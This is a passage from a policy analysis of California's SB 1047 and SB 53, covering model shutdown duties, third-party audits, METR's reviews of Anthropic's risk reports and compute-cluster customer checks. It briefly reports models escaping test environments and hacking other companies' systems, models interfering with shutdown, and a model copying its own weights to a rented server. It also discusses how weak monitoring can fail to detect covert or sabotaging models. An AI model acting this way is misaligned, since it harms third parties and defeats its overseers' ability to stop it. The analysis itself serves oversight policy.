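SB 1047 also did not give any agency the power to order a developer to use this capability. The June 2024 draft came closer. It would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a full shutdown, or even the deletion of the model and its weights, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Those remedies were available only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the final bill, the Attorney General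 could still have asked for an injunction, but a developer that refused to act could have kept its model running until a judge ruled.

California's more recent proposals treat the capability to shut a model down separately from the power to order a shutdown. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November 18 statement from the Governor of California, recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would need both, because an order achieves little if the company cannot carry it out, and a company that can shut down its model may not want to while the model is earning billions of dollars.

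### What SB 53 asks for instead

SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to shut down a model. *California's SB 53*, a guide to the act by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists the shutdown mandate among the controversial provisions of SB 1047 that the new bill left out. SB 53 instead requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

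One company might write that it would stop the model within ten minutes, and another that a committee would meet to discuss the options. Both have described a response, but the first is now legally bound to meet its ten-minute deadline, while the second only has to hold a meeting. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the second version.

The final act also dropped the July draft's requirement to disclose information about shutdown, so a company that cannot shut its model down can comply without telling anyone, as long as it does not mislead people about it.

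The response may also start late. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and, as the Future of Privacy Forum puts it, a model "deliberately evading developer safeguards". A model that behaves strangely but has not hurt anyone or evaded any safeguard may not have caused a critical safety incident, in which case the framework need not explain what the company would do. SB 1047 also let developers choose their own conditions for a shutdown, but reasonable care would probably have required some of them to apply before anyone got hurt.

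### Five cases

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent that it runs on its own servers, and the agent starts using customers' passwords to break into their suppliers' systems. SB 1047's shutdown duty would have applied in full and would have helped, because the developer controls every copy.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement might have added less than one would expect. A company that runs a model as an online service already needs a way to take it down for ordinary reasons, such as a serious bug. The requirement would have mattered more for copies that the service team doesn't manage, and for ensuring that somebody had settled the conditions for a shutdown in advance. Otherwise, the engineer on duty would have to decide alone whether to cut off every paying customer.

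**The model is only in internal use.** The duty would have helped more here. The bill defined full shutdown by what the developer controlled, so the duty applied whether or not the developer had released the model. The bill's exemption for testing did not cover the shutdown duty. A company may have no single off switch for internal work, because many research teams start their own copies on different machines. There are also no outside customers to complain when something goes wrong.

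OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that models in the company's internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised another company's systems. A full shutdown would stop a model from continuing such an attack if someone noticed it, but it would not undo the damage. Any ordinary malware the model had installed on someone else's computers would keep running, because it is not a copy of the model.

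Including training also matters. During reinforcement learning, a model may write and run programs thousands of times a day, so it can do harm before it is finished.

If the developer had already published the model's weights, the duty to be able to shut the model down would have been almost useless. The developer could have stopped its own copies, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using them. Taking down the download page would only have prevented new downloads from that page. For an open model, SB 1047's real protection was the ban on release, which required the developer to consider the danger while it still had the only copy.

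The shutdown duty also would not have helped if someone had stolen the weights, because the thief's copy would be outside the developer's control. Shutting down the developer's own copies would cut off legitimate customers while the thief could keep using the model. Good security before the theft and a quick warning afterwards might help. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off certain customers, which would be of some use if the thief rented machines from one of them.

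Suppose California hospitals use a model to check drug doses, and the developer finds that other copies of the same model are attacking banks. If the developer stops every copy, nurses suddenly lose a check they rely on. If it leaves the hospital copies running, a model it no longer trusts stays connected to hospital computers. Power grids raise the same problem, but a sudden stop there could affect millions of people at once.

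SB 1047 did not specify which option the developer should choose. The developer had to consider the disruption but did not have to warn the hospitals or help them prepare a backup. The clause mentioned the risk of stopping "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that a developer could stop the most dangerous copies first and give the hospitals a few hours to switch to manual checks.

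SB 53 has no equivalent to SB 1047's duty to consider the disruption a shutdown could cause. That duty would probably have helped a little, because developers would have had to find out who depended on their models. But it might also have given a reluctant company a respectable excuse for delay. It applied only "when enacting a full shutdown", which is a bad time to start identifying the hospitals that rely on a model. A stronger law would have required developers and hospitals to plan for losing the model beforehand.

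### The open-source objection

The best-known objection to the shutdown duty was that it would make open release impossible. A developer cannot stop copies of its model on other people's computers, so a law requiring it to be able to stop every copy would bar it from publishing the weights. A remote switch built into the model would not solve the problem, because anyone with the weights and the software that runs them could remove it.

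Critics could reasonably read the June 2024 draft's definition of a full shutdown as covering a model wherever it was running. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary, a full shutdown meant stopping "any of" three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives controlled by the developer. The limit to what the developer controlled applied only to derivatives.

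The draft could also be read differently. It counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a downloaded copy arguably came under the third item, where the limit did apply. The words "any of" were also oddly weak, because taken literally they might have let a developer satisfy the duty by showing that it could stop a training run, even if it could not stop the finished model.

The committee thought the draft already covered only models that developers controlled. It wrote that open-source developers could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But a committee's analysis does not bind a court, so a developer deciding whether to publish a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars would want that assurance in the law itself.

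The objection fails against the bill that passed in August, because the legislature had fixed both problems by then. The final definition limited the second item to a covered model "controlled by a developer" and replaced "any" with "all", so a developer had to be able to stop everything it controlled and nothing else.

The Future of Privacy Forum, writing after Newsom signed SB 53, reports that critics had called SB 1047's shutdown mandate technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Stopping every copy of a model in the world is infeasible, but the final version of SB 1047 did not require it. A company can stop the copies it runs itself mostly through good record-keeping and engineering.

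SB 1047 would still have discouraged some open releases of very dangerous models. The ban and the duty of reasonable care would have done this, not the shutdown requirement.

The amendment removed an impossible demand, but it also meant that the shutdown duty offered almost no protection against a dangerous open model.

### How ready are developers?

Outsiders cannot easily tell how quickly a leading developer could stop one of its models. SB 53 does not require companies to publish how long a shutdown would take or whether they have practiced one. The 2026 incidents are better evidence of whether companies notice a problem than of how fast they can act on it.

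The Governor of California's November statement refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. In September, the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) had described agents hacking other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". Even a fast shutdown switch helps only if the developer monitors its models well enough to know when to use it, and SB 1047's definition of full shutdown did not address monitoring.

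OpenAI itself wants to use the lessons of these incidents to strengthen monitoring and incident response, among other things, and says the whole industry needs stronger safety and security standards. This suggests that a company's existing arrangements may not be good enough, though OpenAI is not saying that it cannot stop its models.

In some experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. This is a good reason to test the shutdown mechanism regularly and to keep the model from accessing it.

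California has begun to look into emergency response itself. Newsom asked a group of experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford, to explore how companies and the state could ensure someone could stop a dangerous model before it did more harm. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted the experts and the Office of Emergency Services before making its recommendations in November.

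The most useful word in those recommendations may be "verified". SB 1047 required a working switch, and its annual audits would have covered that requirement among others. But a company could still have passed on good documents if the auditor didn't test its claims strictly. A realistic drill would reveal more. It would involve stopping every copy of a model in a test environment, timing the shutdown, and then searching for copies still running. Even that would not show whether executives would be willing to shut down their most profitable product.

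### The December 2026 proposals

The recommendations soon gained political support. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

Without waiting for him, legislators introduced a package of AI bills on Monday, December 7, the first day of the new session. According to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), the package would temporarily pause self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight, create safety standards, and "ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI".

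SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down and to describe in writing when they would do so. A new law that required only a written plan would be weaker, because a company could describe a shutdown it had never tried. The law would go further than SB 1047 if it required independent tests as well as a plan.

The other powers in the package would mostly slow AI development rather than shut a model down. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act would apply to the five fastest-moving developers, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would limit the share of computing power they could use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter.

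The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) adds that the office could intervene if progress became fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could limit frontier research and development, restrict the use of AI to automate that research, or delay a new model's internal use. Senator Jerry McNerney's bills would temporarily pause work on recursive self-improvement and require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously.

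A limit on research might stop a training run, which was the first part of SB 1047's full shutdown. Delaying internal use would keep a new model away from the company's staff. But neither measure would clearly give the state the emergency power that Newsom's November recommendations called for, which is to switch off a model that millions of people are already using. The legislature would have to grant that power separately, and even then the state could not make a developer stop a copy that someone else had stolen or downloaded.

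## Mandatory third-party audits

SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2026. The auditor would have checked whether the developer was complying with section 22603, which contained most of the developer's duties. SB 53 does not require any audits.

### What the auditor would have done

The final text of *SB 1047* required the developer to show the auditor any unredacted material necessary for the audit. The auditor then had to write a report, signed by the lead auditor, that assessed in detail what the developer had done to comply, listed any violations and recommended improvements. The report also had to assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had any real power.

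The developer would have published a redacted copy of the audit report and sent that copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version. It could redact only what it reasonably needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The bill exempted reports held by the Attorney General from California's public records law, so a competitor could not have obtained one through a records request.

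Parts of the auditor's job would have been simple, such as checking whether the developer had published its protocol. But the auditor would also have had to judge whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether a model posed an unreasonable risk, roughly the questions a jury would have faced after a disaster.

The audit would also have come late. A developer might finish a model in February, deploy it in March, and learn from the auditor in December that its tests had been inadequate, by which time it might have replaced the model twice. The bill did not require an auditor's approval before release, so the audits would have been better at catching a company's recurring poor practices than at stopping a particular bad release.

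A developer that refused to hire an auditor would have broken the law, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to hire one. But a fine for violating section 22603 would have required harm or an imminent threat, so the developer probably would not have been fined for skipping the audit unless a court had first ordered one. Auditors would have been easier to fine, because an intentional or reckless violation of the audit rules would have been enough even if nobody had been hurt. Their fines would have been capped at $10 million for related violations.

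### The rules and records behind the audit

The first audits might have taken place without any binding rules. The Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027, a year after the audit requirement began, to issue regulations on the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits. Until then, auditors only had to follow "best practices for auditors", in a field that hardly had any. (The audit clause also cited the wrong subdivision for these regulations, one about computing thresholds. A court would surely have ignored the slip.)

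The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five of its nine members, subject to Senate confirmation. One would have come from the open-source community and one from the AI industry, and the other three would have been experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of any background.

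Nobody with a financial interest in a company the board regulated could have served on it. That would have excluded an OpenAI engineer with shares in the company, so the industry seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller firm. The board would have been less independent of politicians than of industry, because whoever appointed a member could also have removed them.

SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. An auditor who doubted a reassuring result could then have rerun the test rather than rely on the documents alone. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards.

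The bill also required the developer to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, every year and within 30 days of first using or releasing a new model. The statement had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's protocol would not prevent them even if followed. The officer had to describe how they had verified compliance, including what they had read and what tests supported the statement, and give contact details for any outsiders they had relied on.

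An executive who has to sign such a statement has good reason to question the safety team first. If an audit later found serious violations, the statement would also show what the executive had checked. SB 53 bans misleading statements about risk, but it doesn't require any officer to certify that the company has obeyed the law.

### Audits, evaluations, reviews and embedded staff

People use "third-party audit" for several kinds of work that produce different information. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, and to add safeguards if the score is too high.

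- A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the test, kept the records and added the safeguards, as its legal duties required.
- A capability evaluator runs a pathogen test on the model and reports what the model can do, perhaps without ever learning how the company used the result.
- A reviewer of the company's risk report reads its written argument that the model is safe enough and judges whether the evidence supports it.
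- An embedded auditor works inside the company for months with access like an employee's, and might notice that the testing team has dropped the hardest questions.

SB 1047 required only the compliance audit, although its auditors would have needed some of the other skills to judge whether a risk was reasonable. A company can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. It might, for example, keep every safety promise and still have a dangerous model.

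### How the audits dropped out of SB 53

SB 53 briefly included audits that would have checked only whether developers were following "their own safety protocols", according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing. The committee delayed the start of the audits until 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

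This made them much narrower than SB 1047's audits. The hypothetical company that gives its model an annual biology quiz would have passed, because the auditor would have confirmed that it gave the quiz on time. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have had to report that the quiz did not amount to reasonable care. The narrower audit would still have caught a company that published an excellent plan but didn't follow it.

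By September, the bill no longer required audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the September 11 hearing, lists their removal first among the concessions to the bill's opponents. No audit would have taken place before 2030, so dropping the requirement saved developers nothing for the next four years. But a fixed date would have given accounting firms and safety researchers a reason to start training auditors.

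In a change that got less attention, the legislature also reduced what developers must disclose about outside testers. The July text required a developer releasing a model to disclose the results of any third-party assessment, how much access the testers had before release, whether they were independent, and whether the developer had limited what they could tell the public or the government.

Under the final act, a large developer only has to summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" and describe in its framework its approach to using them. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. A developer could also report that outsiders had tested its model for two weeks without mentioning that the company could veto their findings, unless the omission was serious enough to violate the ban on misleading statements.

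### Relying on whistleblowers

Without audits, the state must learn about violations of SB 53 largely from developers and their employees. Developers write the frameworks, the transparency reports and the summaries of risk from internal use, and they file most of the incident reports. If a company publishes a good plan but skips the expensive parts, probably only its employees will know.

Employees are a poor substitute for auditors, who have a duty to look for violations and a right to see the documents. Employees see only what they come across in their jobs, and they have to decide whether it is serious enough to risk their careers over.

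SB 1047 required third-party audits and gave whistleblowers broad protection. It protected reports of an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover.

The July version of SB 53 also protected contractors and employees generally. It would have barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk from talking to the Attorney General. That could have mattered a lot for outside evaluators, who often sign confidentiality agreements. The committee's September analysis no longer lists such a clause.

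The final act limits the new whistleblower protection to "covered employees", whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

"Illusion" is too strong for some cases. Suppose a safety team member, a server engineer and an outside tester on contract all notice that a company is not running the tests it promised in its framework. SB 53 protects the safety team member. Breaking the framework violates SB 53, so the server engineer can probably rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 does not protect the outside tester if the company ends the contract.

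Now suppose the framework never promised those tests, so the company is obeying the law even though its model is dangerous. The engineer may have no violation to report, in which case the general law doesn't help. The safety team member is still protected, but only if they reasonably believe the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The narrowing does the most damage in this situation, which could easily arise because SB 53 lets companies write weak frameworks.

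The act does require large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report problems internally, with monthly updates on the investigation. From 2027, the Attorney General must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary of the reports it has reviewed from these employees.

### What outside reviewers have found

Voluntary reviews provide the best evidence of what mandatory audits might reveal. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has done several, mostly of Anthropic.

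*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this case on eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and its feedback led only to minor changes.

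Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

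That last finding strongly supports giving auditors unredacted material, since anyone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. An SB 1047 auditor with the same findings might have concluded that the risk was too low for the ban on dangerous models to apply, but that the company had not investigated the risk rigorously enough.

METR's earlier reviews also focused on whether Anthropic had supported its conclusions. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then a revised version of it.

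METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to publish a revised version of this report as well. Outside reviews can apparently get a willing company to improve its arguments, though getting it to delay a product is harder.

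Anthropic has since given METR much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, that a six-person METR team had begun using Anthropic's internal tools and systems with nearly the same permissions as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic also supplied computers and office space, and it cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

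Two publications based on extensive private data followed on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company has an obvious interest in deciding that it has not reached such a threshold, so an outsider should check this kind of judgment.

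The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

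METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to describe the missing evidence in general terms. It warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR on the points where a second opinion would help most. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could at least have read the full audit report.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is encouraging that four competitors were willing to work with the same outside group. But they all volunteered, and a company with something to hide can decline, so voluntary reviews like this one may understate what compulsory audits would find.

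*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a more favorable view of verification under SB 53. Ziosi (2026), writing with a group led by Scott Singer, describes the act as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The description of the government's power is generous, because the act itself does not let the state send in an auditor or demand an unredacted framework. The report acknowledges that the system is incomplete and says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

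### Objections to compulsory audits

The most practical objection is that there are too few qualified auditors. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that Illinois has required an audit by "a profession that does not exist". SB 1047 would have required auditors sooner, because its audits were to begin about sixteen months after the bill passed.

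The committee's answer in July 2025 was to wait until 2030 to require audits. Another possible reply is that few people will train as AI auditors until somebody has to hire them. Few companies build models large enough for either California bill to cover, so the first audits would not need thousands of people. METR's team at Anthropic has six people. But those six could not also audit every other major developer, and a rushed audit by a firm that doesn't understand AI might be worse than none if people trusted it.

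The lack of settled standards is a harder problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

This is a serious objection to relying on capability evaluations and to asking an auditor whether a developer took reasonable care. It is a much weaker objection to the audit that SB 53 dropped, because checking whether a company ran a test it had promised to run doesn't require a settled science of AI risk.

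Auditors may also be too lenient with the companies that pay them. SB 1047 would have let developers choose their own auditors, although the state's regulations would have had to address auditor independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and provide funding.

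Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

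Gyges wrote this in September 2026, before METR published its reviews of the August risk report. Those reviews were critical enough to suggest that social ties had not made METR lenient. But the point about authority still holds. Under SB 1047, a developer could have replaced an auditor it disliked, which is a real weakness, but it would still have been required to have one.

The pool of experts is also small, and people often change jobs within it. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, Dean Ball at OpenAI, and Michael Chen at the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports. These moves are not improper, but strict independence rules would disqualify some of the people who know the most.

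Finally, auditors could leak secrets. A company's unredacted security plan shows where its defenses are weak, which would help anyone trying to steal a model. SB 1047 limited auditors to the material they needed and kept their full reports out of public records, but left any detailed security rules for auditors to the regulations. An embedded team can work on the company's own computers, as METR's does at Anthropic, so less material has to leave the company.

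### SB 813 and AB 1405

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that address the shortage of auditors and standards. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the laws create a framework for "independent verification organizations" and a state registry of AI auditors.

SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets out how the verification organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive. In June, McNerney's office said in *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification* that the bill would create a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials to write voluntary safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzing an earlier version, described an "advanced safety standard" for systems that go well beyond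 the legal minimum. A developer might want to meet such a standard to reassure customers or insurers.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates the auditor registry and sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, describes an enrollment process for auditors and minimum standards for audits. That version also protected auditors' employees who reported violations by their own firm. The registry need not be fully running until January 1, 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*.

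The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, meet the commission's standards, or get a model verified before releasing it.

According to a California Legislature analysis, the 2025 version of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law required. If the signed law kept that definition, its rules for auditors won't apply to audits of frontier developers until the legislature separately requires those audits, because SB 53 does not. If the July version of SB 53 had survived, the registry would have been ready a year before the first mandatory audits.

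### The Assure Act

On December 7, 2026, California lawmakers introduced the Assure Act, which would require third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. The bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. State officials could stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

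The Assure Act would go further than SB 1047 in one respect, by placing auditors inside the company. Under SB 1047, auditors could have checked a developer's records once a year and then left. An auditor inside the company could notice within a week that staff had skipped a safety test, perhaps before the model's release. If the state also had the power to stop training, it could act on a warning while the model was still unfinished.

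The value of mandatory audits would depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether they can report directly to the state. The law should also stop companies from redacting what the auditors send to the state. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data in the fall of 2026, but the company could still remove most of the key evidence from the published assessment.

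## Customer checks by operators of computing clusters

Section 22604 of SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters. It did so because most of the bill's other requirements, including audits, relied on developers to identify themselves. A company that secretly trained an enormous model would not have published a safety plan or sent the Attorney General anything, but it would have needed thousands of chips, and if it rented them, their owner would have known about it.

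A duty like this is a "know-your-customer" rule. Banks follow similar rules, which make it harder to launder money through an anonymous account. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 draft, quotes Wiener as saying the section was meant to help prevent "dangerous misuse of AI systems by malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries".

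SB 53 has nothing similar. It imposes no duties on a company that merely supplies computing power.

### What the operator had to do

The checks applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, the operator needed written policies and procedures to:

- collect the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details, and means and source of payment, including any account number or cryptocurrency wallet;
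- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- validate the information and repeat the assessment before each further use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with the date and time of each access;
- keep appropriate records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

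The March draft required repeat checks only once a year, so the final version was stricter for a customer that trained several large models in a row.

The operator did not have to refuse any customer, and it had to report information only if the Attorney General asked. It did not have to check whether the customer had a safety and security protocol. If a customer admitted that it was about to train a covered model without a safety plan, the operator could have recorded this and still rented out the chips.

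The shutdown clause became broader as the bill developed. In June 2024, it covered only resources used to train a covered model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final version applied to resources used to train or run any model, covered or not. An operator can cut off a customer's machines without the customer's help, which would matter if a developer refused to stop its model or could not be reached.

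The bill did not specify when an operator should shut down a customer's model, and it gave no official the power to order a shutdown. Only developers had a duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure. An operator would often know less than the developer about which hospitals or power companies depended on the model, so it had more reason to ask before shutting it down.

Section 22604 of SB 1047 let an operator serve customers from any country as long as it did the checks, whereas export controls restrict who can obtain American technology abroad. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the US Commerce Department reviews applications to export advanced chips. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model, rather than the operator that rented it chips, was responsible for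 the model's safety.

### How big a cluster?

SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could train AI, was linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to reach the 10^26-operation threshold for a covered model.

No real training run is that fast, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the cluster achieves 40 percent of its maximum speed, the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

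It is harder to say how many chips this is, because the bill counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how precise the numbers had to be. A chip can store each number in 16 bits, or in 8 or even 4 bits to work faster with less precision. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for the H100, a standard chip for AI training when the bill passed, and the newer B200. It leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that can double the advertised speed.

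| Number format | H100 chips needed for 10^20 | B200 chips needed for 10^20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit | about 101,000 | about 44,000 |
| 8-bit | about 51,000 | about 22,000 |
| 4-bit | not supported | about 11,000 |

The words "theoretical maximum" suggest that capacity is measured in the chips' fastest number format, so a data center with about 11,000 B200s would probably have met the definition. A customer training a model there in 16-bit format would get only a quarter of that speed. At 40 percent utilization, it would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, compared with 29 days in the fastest format.

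A cluster below the legal threshold can also train a covered model, but it takes longer. At half the threshold and 40 percent of its capacity, the run takes about 58 days, and the operator would have had no duties under section 22604. A customer could also have split the work between two smaller clusters owned by different companies, and neither operator would have had to check the customer. Splitting the work is technically harder because the clusters have to exchange data over a slower connection.

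The training run must also cost more than $100 million for the model to be covered. Running about 44,000 B200s for 29 days takes some 31 million chip-hours, which cost less than $100 million if the average rental price is below about $3.24 per chip-hour. Training in 8-bit format at the same 40 percent utilization takes half as many hours, which raises the break-even price to about $6.48.

As chips improved, more data centers would have reached the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, so more operators would have needed written procedures. But as computing got cheaper, the $100 million cost test would have exempted larger and larger training runs. The state agency could not have adjusted the definition of a cluster to compensate.

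### Four users of computing power

If a well-known AI company trains its next model in its own data center, Section 22604 does not apply because there is no customer, but the state already knows about the company, and the bill's duties on developers apply. An earlier draft was less clear about this because it excluded "a computing cluster" from the definition of a developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked whether OpenAI could escape the bill by buying a cluster to train its next model, and the committee's amendments removed the exclusion.

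The rule would have been most useful in the case of a well-funded start-up that the state government didn't know about. If such a company rented 30,000 B200s for two months at $3 per chip-hour, it would spend about $130 million and, at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit format, perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The cluster's operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid, and whether it seemed to be training a covered model.

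A cloud company surely knows the name and bank of a customer that spends $130 million, even without a legal requirement. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for those records. Few operators are this large, so the office could have sent all of them the same request every three months. If the records listed a company that had never sent the state a safety and security protocol, the Attorney General would have had an obvious lead, perhaps while the company's model was still in training.

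Under SB 53, a start-up with little revenue does not have to publish anything about its model until the model is released. If the start-up only uses the model internally, the state might not learn about the model unless something goes wrong and the company reports the problem.

A foreign customer renting through a shell company would have been harder to catch. The operator might have collected the name of a Delaware company, an American bank account and a corporate email address, all genuine. Section 22604 did not expressly require the operator to find out who owned the company. The source of payment might have provided a clue, and the connection records might have shown engineers logging in from abroad, unless they disguised their location.

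The bill also let operators accept corporate contact details in place of information about a specific person. This sensibly protected employees' privacy, but it would have made the checks easier for a shell company to satisfy. Because operators had to consider industry best practices, a careful one might have asked about ownership anyway. SB 1047 would not have prohibited the rental even if the operator had discovered the real customer.

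Finally, suppose a thief has stolen a finished model and only wants to run it. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model uses a trillion parameters for every token, then producing a billion tokens, enough text to fill several thousand books, takes about 2 × 10^21 operations. That is only one fifty-thousandth of 10^26. A single server with eight B200s has enough memory to hold such a model in 8-bit format.

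The thief would therefore have used far too little computing power for section 22604 to apply. The operator would not have had to identify the thief or be able to shut down the server, though most cloud companies can close an account at any time. A thief who fine-tuned the model heavily enough to create a new covered model might have triggered the checks, but removing its safeguards could take far less fine-tuning. A model that copied its own weights to a rented server would have been just as hard to find.

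### Was the rule worth having?

Apart from whistleblowing, section 22604 was the only part of SB 1047 that could have led the state to a developer it didn't know existed. This is a good argument for the rule, because a company that hides from the state is more likely than others to ignore its safety duties. The records could also have helped the state check on known developers, since SB 1047 required a protocol before training began and a cloud company's records would show when a customer had started using the chips.

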